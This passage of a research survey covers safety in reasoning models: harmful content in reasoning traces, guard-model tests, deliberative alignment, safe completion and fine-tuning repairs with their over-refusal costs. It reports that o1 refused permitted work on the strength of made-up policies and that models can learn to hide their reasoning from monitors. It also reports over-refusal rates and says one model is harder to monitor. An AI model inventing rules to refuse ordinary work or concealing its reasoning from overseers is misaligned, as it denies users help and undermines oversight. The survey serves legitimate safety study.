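| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 41.3% | 27.2% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 23.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.6% | 55.5% |
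| Qwen3-8B | 4.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.9% | 59.2% |

More than half of the full R1's average trace was warnings and safe alternatives, and almost a quarter was harmful content. Many of its traces probably contained a lot of both.

Models with a larger harmful share also tended to give riskier answers. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation compares averages for 19 models, so it does not show that a more harmful trace leads to a more harmful answer within a single response.

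The largest Qwen3 model had a much higher harmful share than the 8B and 32B versions. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to help, which leads the model to treat harmful goals as reasonable assumptions. They also found that turning reasoning on made answers safer in mid-sized Qwen3 models but riskier in the smallest and largest ones. Ri and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made Qwen3-8B comply with more harmful prompts. Most of their prompts were disguised, which may explain the difference.

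### Discussing harm and enabling it

A model that refuses for a good reason usually has to consider what is dangerous about the request. A judge may flag a reasoning trace that does this as well as one that gives a set of instructions, although the two are not harmful in the same way.

Some of the printed examples in *Chain of Risk* are hard to classify. In one leak, a user asked the 1.5B distilled Qwen model how to injure a child and make it look like an accident. The printed excerpt of the trace includes a statement that this is illegal and the idea of a demonstration with props. The final answer contains much the same suggestion but counts as safe. The researchers removed dangerous details from the excerpts, so the full trace may be more harmful. In one escape, a prisoner asked about ways to break out of jail. The trace counts as safe although it includes ideas about tools for getting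 through doors and locks.

People also disagree about such cases. The researchers compared ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.62 on whether a trace was unsafe, compared with 0.71 for a human and a language-model judge. Language-model judges seem about as reliable as people here, but neither provides a firm standard.

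Harmful content is harder to detect in long traces. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes a guard model built for traces and instructed to expect harmful content within a large amount of harmless text. Kakkar and colleagues note that, in tests for that project, the F1 scores of Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service dropped by up to 20 points on reasoning traces. They attribute the drop to traces that mix safe and unsafe content and often mention harmful topics innocently.

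#### Testing the guard models

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the guard models rather than the reasoning models. They collected 1,993 safe and unsafe prompts in English and Chinese and had four open models respond to each. These were Qwen3-8B, a small Gemma 4 model, and a version of each with its refusals removed. Three larger language models labelled every prompt, trace and answer by majority vote.

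Of the 5,000 responses kept, 46% had unsafe traces and 45% had unsafe answers. These shares do not measure how often reasoning models fail, because half of the models had been altered to stop refusing. They also do not give the number of leaks (unsafe trace, safe answer), because escapes (safe trace, unsafe answer) offset leaks when the two totals are compared.

Eighteen guard models averaged F1 scores of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. The best model on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.3. The average gap between answers and traces was fairly small, but it reached 10 points for WildGuard. The researchers discarded every response with a missing trace or answer, which was more than a third of them. Because of the 6,000-token limit, some of the discarded responses may have been the longest and hardest cases.

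Even the best guard model would have trouble finding rare leaks, because it missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. If 10 out of 1,000 traces were unsafe, it would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 156 safe traces. This is a good reason to treat small leak rates with caution unless people have checked the flagged traces.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the guard models' explanations identified the right evidence. The best explanations scored below 15 out of 100 for overlap with the passages chosen by the labelling models. This measure compares words, so an explanation could score badly even if it described the problem correctly in different words or pointed to a different harmful passage.

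### Whether to train traces to look safe

Developers could reduce leaks by rewarding safe traces during training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses such a reward. A language model gives the trace half a point if it identifies every key risk and half a point if it contains nothing harmful, not even speculation about specific materials or techniques that could cause harm.

A model could learn to write acceptable traces without changing what it does. In its model card, OpenAI says its research showed that models can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training directly penalises "bad thoughts". *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal information from it. A developer who trains traces to look safe may therefore remove harmful text that users could read, but also lose a warning that the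 model is about to do something harmful.

For this reason, OpenAI put no direct pressure on the traces of its GPT-OSS models. DeepSeek, by contrast, applied R1's safety reward to the trace as well as the answer. GPT-OSS-20B and R1 both had very low leak rates in *Chain of Risk*, at 0.02% and 0.06% respectively. The models differ in too many ways to show which policy works better, but GPT-OSS-20B is evidence that a model can have few severe leaks without direct pressure on its traces.

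#### Cleaner traces, less change in the answers

*Chain of Risk* also tested a way to make traces safer without further training. For each of the 20 principles, the method compares the model's activations at the prompt with those from earlier safe and unsafe examples. If they are closer to the unsafe examples, it pushes them towards the safe ones. The table shows how many of 2,000 responses had an unsafe trace or answer before and after this change.

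| Model | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |

In MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, unsafe traces fell by 77% but unsafe answers fell by 24%. Afterwards, the model produced 161 unsafe answers and 54 unsafe traces, so at least 107 unsafe answers must have followed a safe trace. That is an escape rate of at least 5.4%, compared with 0.36% for the unaltered model on the main set of prompts. In the distilled 7B model, unsafe traces and answers fell by almost the same amount, so this gap is not inevitable.

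This intervention changed the models' activations, so it is only indirect evidence about training. But it shows that a model's traces can become much safer while its answers improve far less. A monitor that read only traces would have become less useful for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero.

#### Rewarding the trace and the answer

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues tested a reward for safe traces directly. For harmful prompts, their training method, SARA, uses:

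reward = ½ × trace safety × (1 − k/N) + ½ × answer safety

N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. If that sentence comes after four others in a trace of 20, the trace scores 0.9 for safety and the answer scores 1, the reward is ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ = 0.86. If no such sentence appears, the trace adds nothing to the reward, which then cannot exceed 0.5. For harmless prompts, the method rewards answers that do not refuse.

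The researchers compared this with a method that rewards only the answer, using the R1 model distilled into Qwen3. On ordinary harmful prompts, the results were:

| Training | Safe answers | Trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Reward for both | 95.4% | 96.4% |

Rewarding only the answer produced almost all of the gain in agreement and also led to more safe answers. In the 14B distilled Qwen model, agreement was slightly higher with the answer-only reward (95.8% compared with 94.6%). Rewarding the trace helped considerably when an attacker had tampered with the reasoning, but these results give little reason to do it for ordinary requests.

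The test also cannot show whether the traces remained informative. The same language model identified safety-aware sentences during training and in the final evaluation, so a model that had only learned to include a suitable sentence would score well on both. A better test would check whether people or monitors that were not used in training could still predict unsafe answers from the traces.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes training models to write more informative traces without feedback from any particular monitor. This is meant to discourage models from developing links between trace and output that a reader could not follow. The paper acknowledges that the method does not rule out hidden reasoning, and that a good score on one test could create false confidence in traces that would mislead another monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a recent commercial model,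 GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

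## Training models to reason from written safety rules

A reasoning model can use its reasoning trace to check a request against safety rules, if training has taught it the rules and rewarded it for applying them. OpenAI based o1's safety training on this idea and called the method deliberative alignment. The results are the strongest evidence that reasoning can improve safety, because o1 gave fewer harmful answers than the chat model GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

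OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why chat models fail. They have to answer immediately, however difficult the request, and work out the rules from labelled examples. In earlier methods, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, people or other models used written rules to rate answers, and the model in training learned only from the ratings, without seeing the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. The training data also differs, because OpenAI's method trains the model to write text that includes the content of the rules.

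### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It then trains the model in four steps:

1. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. OpenAI adds the written policy for that category to the prompt, and the model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
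2. A judge model with access to the policy scores these responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining traces and answers.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts without seeing the policy. A judge that does see it helps set the reward.

The third step is what teaches the model the rules. If x is the prompt, s the policy, c the trace and y the answer, then:

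responses come from p(c, y | s, x), but training raises p(c, y | x)

The model wrote the original trace with the policy in its context. To make the same trace likely without the policy, it has to learn the rules and which requests each one applies to. People still write the policies, but they don't have to write example traces or label answers by hand.

In an example from OpenAI, a user disguised a request for payment methods that the police could not trace. In its reasoning trace, o1 identified the request, recalled a rule against helping people break the law, and noted that the user was trying to trick it. It then refused in one sentence.

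### What o1 achieved

OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o and the earlier o1-preview. The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that were not unsafe and the share of harmless prompts that each model answered.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, standard | 99% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Harmful prompts, difficult | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
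| Harmless prompts, standard | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Harmless prompts, XSTest | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |

On the difficult prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 28.7% for GPT-4o to 8% for o1. The gain on harmless prompts was much smaller, about four of XSTest's 250 prompts. The final o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview on both tests.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than whether they reason, so the table does not isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's researchers also ran ablations, in which they changed parts of the training to see what each contributed. According to the introduction to their paper, reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning about safety. This finding does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the reasoning o1 does when it answers.

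Varying how long o1 reasons is a more direct test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, notes that o1 did somewhat better when it had more computing power for each answer. He also points out that OpenAI tested o1 with attacks designed for models without this training, so it might do worse against attacks aimed at its reasoning.

#### Rules that do not exist

A model that reasons from memorized rules can also recall them incorrectly. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 102,000 o1-preview responses, including their reasoning traces, for deception. It flagged 180, and in 91 of these the model's reasoning cited a made-up policy and the model withheld information because of it. In a similar case, a user asked o1 for a study plan to support a university application. The model refused after reasoning that writing the plan would be academic cheating and was therefore not allowed.

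Invented policies appeared in 0.09% of the responses, but this figure is rough. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small validation set, and it screened for deception, so it may have missed cases in which the model openly applied a nonexistent rule.

### From refusal to safe completion

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach o1 and its successor o3 when to comply and when to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers asked o3 for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance in two ways, one that sounded like an engineering problem and one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright.

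A dual-use question has both legitimate and harmful uses. A model has little evidence for judging the user's intent, since a fireworks technician and an attacker could send the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained models to judge their own output instead of the user's intent. These models can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. OpenAI calls the approach safe completion and first used it in GPT-5.

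The first stage works as in deliberative alignment, except that the policy-based traces lead to one of these three kinds of response. Reinforcement learning then uses a different reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on the prompt and the final answer. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Suppose a model could respond to a dual-use question in three ways, with these invented scores:

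| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The last two responses would get the same reward for refusing correctly if both counted as refusals. Here, the model earns the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows.

#### The controlled comparison

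Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They gave one version refusal training and the other safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. Both then responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

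The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its unsafe answers were less severe. The helpfulness averages include only safe responses, so they do not cover exactly the same prompts for both versions.

Both versions reason before they answer, so the difference between them comes from what OpenAI trained them to do with that reasoning.

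#### Why refusals are harder to count

When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5 the pyrotechnics question, it apologised and declined to give figures. It then referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A search for refusal phrases would count this response as a refusal, although a licensed technician might find it useful.

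A guard model that labels answers only as refusals or compliance could also make the opposite error and count a permitted answer as harmful compliance. For example, OpenAI's revised policy lets a model give a broad overview of common methods when a user asks how car thieves work, but the guard model could mislabel this overview because it contains no refusal. The StrongREJECT rubric would probably handle it better because vague answers get a low score.

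OpenAI has also changed its definition of harm. Its policy on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. The model should still refuse when a user states an intention to cause harm. The same answer could break the old policy but satisfy the new one, so OpenAI's safety rates from before and after the change are hard to compare.

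Researchers also use the term "safe completion" to mean different things. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, and contrasts it with earlier work that replaced refusals with safe content. Even if both methods were equally safe, counting refusals would make the method that keeps them look much more cautious.

### GPT-6 Astra

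OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model refused 91.5% of adversarial requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

These rates do not describe ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to get past GPT models, so older models are expected to score low. If the 91.5% comes from similar prompts, part of the gap between the two models results from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra may also have learned to recognise particular attacks. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

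The main metric for difficult conversations from real use is now the safe-completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. It also did better in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intent.

OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate alongside the 91.5%, but warns that Astra's safeguards will at first cause more friction than it intends, including for people who do defensive security work. Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so its refusal rate on identical prompts depends on the account.

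#### How much is due to reasoning

Outside classifiers probably do not explain Astra's gain, because OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that can block harmful requests or answers in production. OpenAI attributes the improvement in cyber refusals to new training techniques for the model itself.

The presence of reasoning alone does not explain the gain either, because GPT-5.6 Sol also reasons before it answers. OpenAI changed several parts of the training between the two models, including the mix of pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra may have learned to reason better about attacks, or it may have seen more of them in training, and the refusal rates are consistent with both explanations.

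Comparing a single model with its reasoning on and off, as Anthropic has done with Claude, is more informative. But a model that has learned to apply safety rules in its reasoning trace may do unusually badly without one, because its training did not prepare it to answer that way. The comparison would then measure how much the model relies on its trace rather than how much reasoning adds to ordinary safety training.

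### Deliberation or reflex

Because GPT-OSS-20B is an open model, outside researchers can test whether this kind of training leads to real deliberation. Ri and colleagues found that the model's refusals were largely predictable before it wrote any reasoning and that it refused many harmless prompts, which suggests that the training often does not lead to real deliberation.

One possible reply is that the model learned during training to represent the likely conclusion before it writes any reasoning. It repeatedly worked through a rule to reach a refusal or an answer, and each update also changed how it processes the prompt. An early prediction would then reflect that earlier deliberation, much as an experienced doctor may recognise a common illness at once and still be able to explain the diagnosis.

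This could explain why GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes are predictable, but not why it over-refuses. If the model had learned to reason carefully about the rules, its first reaction should distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Either it learned something cruder, such as caution about certain subjects, or the rules were too strict for the harmless requests.

Two findings also suggest that the model does more than act on a first reaction. In the close cases that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, its decision settled only gradually. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made the larger GPT-OSS-120B safer when it had to infer a harmful purpose, though general caution may explain part of that improvement.

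#### Smaller models trained on rule-based traces

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on policy-based reasoning traces written by seven other models. A safer or larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students also gave inconsistent answers. Many harmful prompts that had led to an unsafe answer in a single try led to safe answers in more than half of eight responses.

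In these students, then, the prompt alone often did not determine whether a response was safe. At the last token of unsafe responses, the student's internal state was more similar to the original chat model's than it was at the last token of safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose, from the eight responses, the one whose internal state was least similar to the original model's. This reduced harmful compliance by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, while choosing a response at random made almost no difference.

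They conclude that the original model's unsafe behaviour persists after training, even when the student has learned to reason about safety. If so, old habits sometimes override reasoning from rules. But the original model would be unlikely to write a response that discusses safety policies, so the similarity between unsafe responses and the original model's output may partly reflect style. The students also learned from other models' traces, whereas o1 learned from traces that OpenAI's own reasoning model had generated, so the finding may not apply to o1.

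#### Evidence that would settle it

Reading more traces is unlikely to settle the question, because a model could write a sensible argument for a decision it had already made. Traces may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI found that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information.

A better test would train two copies of a model on the same prompts and answers, but include the policy-based traces for only one. Researchers would then compare the copies with reasoning switched off. If the model had learned to apply the deliberation in its traces without writing it out, the copy trained on them should be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the copies did equally well, the traces would have added nothing to what the model learned from the answers about responding without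 reasoning.

Researchers could also test a model at several points during its safety training. If the model gradually learns to decide without written deliberation, its reasoning trace should change many outcomes early in training and fewer later, while its answers remain as accurate. If the trace has little influence from the start, the model probably wasn't deliberating to begin with.

Neither experiment would show whether a fully trained model can still deliberate when it needs to. To test this, researchers could give the model a new written rule that contradicts what it has learned, for example by allowing one kind of request and forbidding another that looks almost the same. A model that reasons from the rule should change its answers to both kinds of request, while one that relies on its first reaction would not. The new rule would have to draw a fine distinction, because a general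 instruction to be careful could increase refusals without any deliberation.

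## Safety training for open reasoning models and what it costs

Anyone can download an open reasoning model and train it further, so researchers outside the large companies have tried to fix models that refuse too few harmful requests. Most of them fine-tune a finished reasoning model on a small set of examples, and their methods differ mainly in what those examples contain. This training can make the model worse at reasoning, and it can also make the model start refusing harmless requests.

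### What the repairs add

The simplest fix is DirectRefusal, a training dataset from Huang and colleagues that pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed reasoning trace and a refusal. The model therefore learns to refuse but not to reason about why.

SafeChain, by Jiang and colleagues, contains full reasoning traces from a larger model. The researchers took 50,000 harmful and harmless instructions from WildJailbreak and generated five responses to each with R1-70B. They kept an instruction only if Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left about 40,000 examples. This filter tends to remove the hardest prompts. A prompt that R1-70B answers safely 80% of the time would pass only about a third of the time.

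Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried using far fewer examples in *STAR-1*. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions, removed duplicates to leave 41,000, and gave each one to DeepSeek-R1 with a written policy for its category. GPT-4o then rated every response for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks, and the researchers selected 1,000 of these, balanced across subjects and sources. Training on STAR-1 raised the safety scores of five distilled R1 models by an average of 40 percentage points and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1. Even fewer examples can be enough, since Yong and Bach's repair used only 50.

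*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful. The sentence is eight tokens long, and the model is not trained on what follows it. Training the 8B distilled Llama model this way took 1.5 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for DirectRefusal. A second version needs no training, because whoever runs the model inserts the sentence at the start of every trace.

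#### ThinkSafe: examples the model writes itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, suspected that training on another model's text costs reasoning ability because it pulls a model away from its own way of writing. Their method, ThinkSafe, has four steps:

1. The researchers add a statement to each harmful prompt that it is harmful and that the model should refuse. They leave harmless prompts unchanged.
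2. The model writes a trace and an answer for every prompt.
3. Llama Guard checks the responses, and the researchers discard those it labels unsafe.
4. The researchers remove the added statement and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses.

As in deliberative alignment, the model learns to produce without help what it first wrote with help.

The theory behind ThinkSafe concerns which safe behaviour is closest to the model's original behaviour. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and α the total probability of all responses that pass the safety filter. The closest safe behaviour, measured by KL divergence, is:

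p⁺(y) = p(y) / α for responses that pass, and 0 for all others

Suppose a model complies with a request 60% of the time, refuses briefly 30% of the time and refuses with an explanation 10% of the time. Filtering out the compliant responses leaves a fraction α = 0.4, so the probability of a brief refusal rises to 75% and that of an explained one to 25%. The brief refusal is still three times as likely as the explained one.

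The added statement in step 1 can disturb this ratio, so ThinkSafe only approximates the ideal. But without the statement, the model produces too few safe responses to the prompts that matter most for its training. Lee and colleagues tested this by applying SafeChain's five-out-of-five filter to Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses. The average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the filtered responses, and 4.5% after ThinkSafe.

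The reasoning in the examples also seems to matter. When the researchers removed the traces from the refusals, the 8B distilled Llama model did worse on the same score, with 33.7% instead of 19.1%, and its reasoning accuracy was lower. In the smallest Qwen3 model, however, removing the traces slightly improved the score.

#### PreSafe: deciding before the trace

Distilled R1 models respond safely to almost every plain harmful request when their reasoning trace is empty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, tried to keep that safety in a model that still reasons. Their method, PreSafe, first records which prompts a safer model refuses, which can be the same model with reasoning switched off. A small classifier learns to predict these refusals, then assigns a refusal probability to each prompt in a larger set.

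During fine-tuning, a temporary component learns to predict the classifier's probability from the reasoning model's activations for the prompt. Training updates the whole model's parameters to reduce the component's errors, so the activations come to carry more information about whether to refuse. The same training teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts without a reasoning trace and to reason about harmless ones. The researchers then discard the component.

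That component greatly reduced harmful compliance with disguised requests. In the 7B distilled Qwen model, the rate on WildJailbreak was 53.6% without it and 18.8% with it. On StrongREJECT, the rate was 11.2% without it and 5.4% with it.

PreSafe may also copy the safer model's mistakes. Ri and colleagues found that three of their four models refused more harmless prompts with reasoning switched off, and a classifier trained on a model's refusals in that mode would learn the unnecessary ones too.

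#### AdvChain: practice in recovering from mistakes

SafeChain and STAR-1 mostly show a model traces that go well from start to finish. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, argue that a model trained this way never learns what to do once its reasoning has gone wrong. They wrote examples that contain a mistake and its correction:

1. They start with a harmful request from STAR-1 and its safe trace.
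2. Another language model inserts a passage partway through the trace in which the reasoning begins to justify helping.
3. The same model adds a correction that identifies the danger and rejects the justification.
4. The rest of the original trace follows, ending in a refusal.

The researchers made 800 examples like this. They made another 200 from harmless requests, inserting a mistaken decision to refuse, followed by a correction and a helpful answer. In tests with different mixtures, more examples of the first kind lowered harmful compliance, and more of the second kind lowered over-refusal.

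Zhu and colleagues support their argument with traces that get steadily more harmful at each step, but they selected traces that began safely and led to a harmful answer, so some rise was inevitable. They have better evidence from a test where they gave models the start of a trace that had already turned towards compliance. The 7B distilled Qwen model then gave a harmful answer in 54.7% of cases after STAR-1 training and 9.3% after AdvChain.

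AdvChain also trains the model to write the mistake itself. When Mao and colleagues tried this in their own repair, it undid much of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues did not test AdvChain with the mistakes left out of the training target. They also judged only final answers, so they would have missed any increase in leaks in the reasoning.

### The cost in reasoning ability

Huang and colleagues coined the term "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability that comes with safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain.

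| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain examples | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model had been before reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain examples reduced accuracy much less, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model.

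Jiang and colleagues reported that SafeChain preserves reasoning ability. They trained two distilled R1 models on all 40,000 of its examples. For comparison, they trained each model on the same instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, a chat model that writes no reasoning trace.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Safe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, none | 40.0% | 83.4% | 39.3% | 36.4% |
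| Qwen 7B, SafeChain | 33.3% | 83.6% | 39.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 33.3% | 79.4% | 14.5% | 95.2% |
| Llama 8B, none | 16.7% | 86.6% | 40.4% | 46.6% |
| Llama 8B, SafeChain | 43.3% | 83.2% | 40.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 16.7% | 70.0% | 17.4% | 98.1% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so the 7B model's drop from 40.0% to 33.3% means it solved ten problems instead of twelve. The standard error of a score near 40% on 30 questions is about nine points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

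The 8B model's increase from 5 correct answers to 13 is harder to attribute to chance, but SafeChain probably did not make it better at mathematics either. The starting score of 16.7% was probably much too low, since other teams measured the same model before any safety training at 53.3% (Jeung and colleagues) and 47.5% (Lee and colleagues). In their tests, SafeChain reduced the 8B model's AIME score to 36.7% and 41.7%, respectively, and had little effect on the 7B model's score.

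The larger tests in *Safety Tax* are less affected by chance. After training on SafeChain examples, s1.1-32B correctly answered 14 fewer of GPQA's 198 questions and 21 fewer of MATH-500's 500. After training on DirectRefusal, it correctly answered 214 fewer on MATH-500. SafeChain therefore probably lowered this model's accuracy modestly, and DirectRefusal certainly lowered it a lot.

#### Why the results differ

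How closely the training examples match the model's own writing style seems to explain part of the disagreement. R1-70B wrote SafeChain's traces, and the distilled R1 models already write in a similar style. When Huang and colleagues trained the 32B distilled model on SafeChain examples, its GPQA score fell by only one point, or two questions, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. After the same training, LIMO lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

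The two teams also trained on different data. Huang and colleagues used only harmful prompts from SafeChain, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the full set, which includes harmless requests that the model learns to answer.

Lee and colleagues repeated several repairs with LoRA, a lighter method than the full fine-tuning in *Safety Tax*. With LoRA, DirectRefusal's effect on average reasoning accuracy varied by model. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points in the 8B distilled Llama model and 1.5 points in the 7B distilled Qwen model, but rose by 1.9 points in Qwen3-8B.

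However, the lighter training also made some safety methods less effective. After STAR-1 training, the 7B distilled model gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts in this test, compared with 1.0% in the original study by Wang and colleagues. SafePath barely changed the StrongREJECT results of either distilled model, although Jeung and colleagues had reported a drop from 37.3% to zero in the 8B model. A method that hardly changes a model is unlikely to damage its reasoning much, so the small losses in these tests are weak evidence of how much damage an effective version would do.

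#### When the teacher is less safe

SafeChain can also make a model less safe. In tests by Lee and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain raised the share of StrongREJECT prompts it answered harmfully from 4.5% to 39.0%. Chen and colleagues found a rise from 26.4% to 40.7% in the same model, and Zhu and colleagues found one from 9.5% to 21.0% in Qwen3-4B. The agreement on direction is fairly strong evidence because the teams' methods differed. Zhu and colleagues trained on only 1,000 SafeChain examples, and Chen and colleagues used a different judge from the other two teams.

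A likely reason is that R1-70B, which did badly on StrongREJECT in Jiang and colleagues' survey, is less safe than the Qwen3 models. The filter removed its unsafe responses, but a model that learns to write like R1-70B may also pick up its general tendency to help. SafeChain made the less cautious distilled models safer, so whether it helps seems to depend on how safe the model was before training.

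### Nine methods, four models, two rates

The studies that introduced these repairs used different tests, so their over-refusal rates are hard to compare. Ri and colleagues tested nine methods on the same difficult prompts they had used to compare reasoning with no reasoning. Three of the methods insert text while the model reasons. SafePath adds its opening sentence, PSR adds regular pauses for the model to review what it has written, and SafeRemind adds safety reminders when the model seems about to settle on a decision.

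The other six change the model through training. STAR-1 and ThinkSafe work as described above. SafeKey adds a training objective for producing a key sentence about safety, and R1-ACT adds a step in which the model assesses harm. STAIR and RAPO train the model to prefer better safety reasoning. RAPO also matches the amount of analysis to the risk.

The first figure in each pair is the harmful-compliance rate and the second is the over-refusal rate.

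| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
| SafePath, no training | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
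| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

None of the nine methods lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, every method raised over-refusal. RAPO, for example, cut that model's harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised its over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%.

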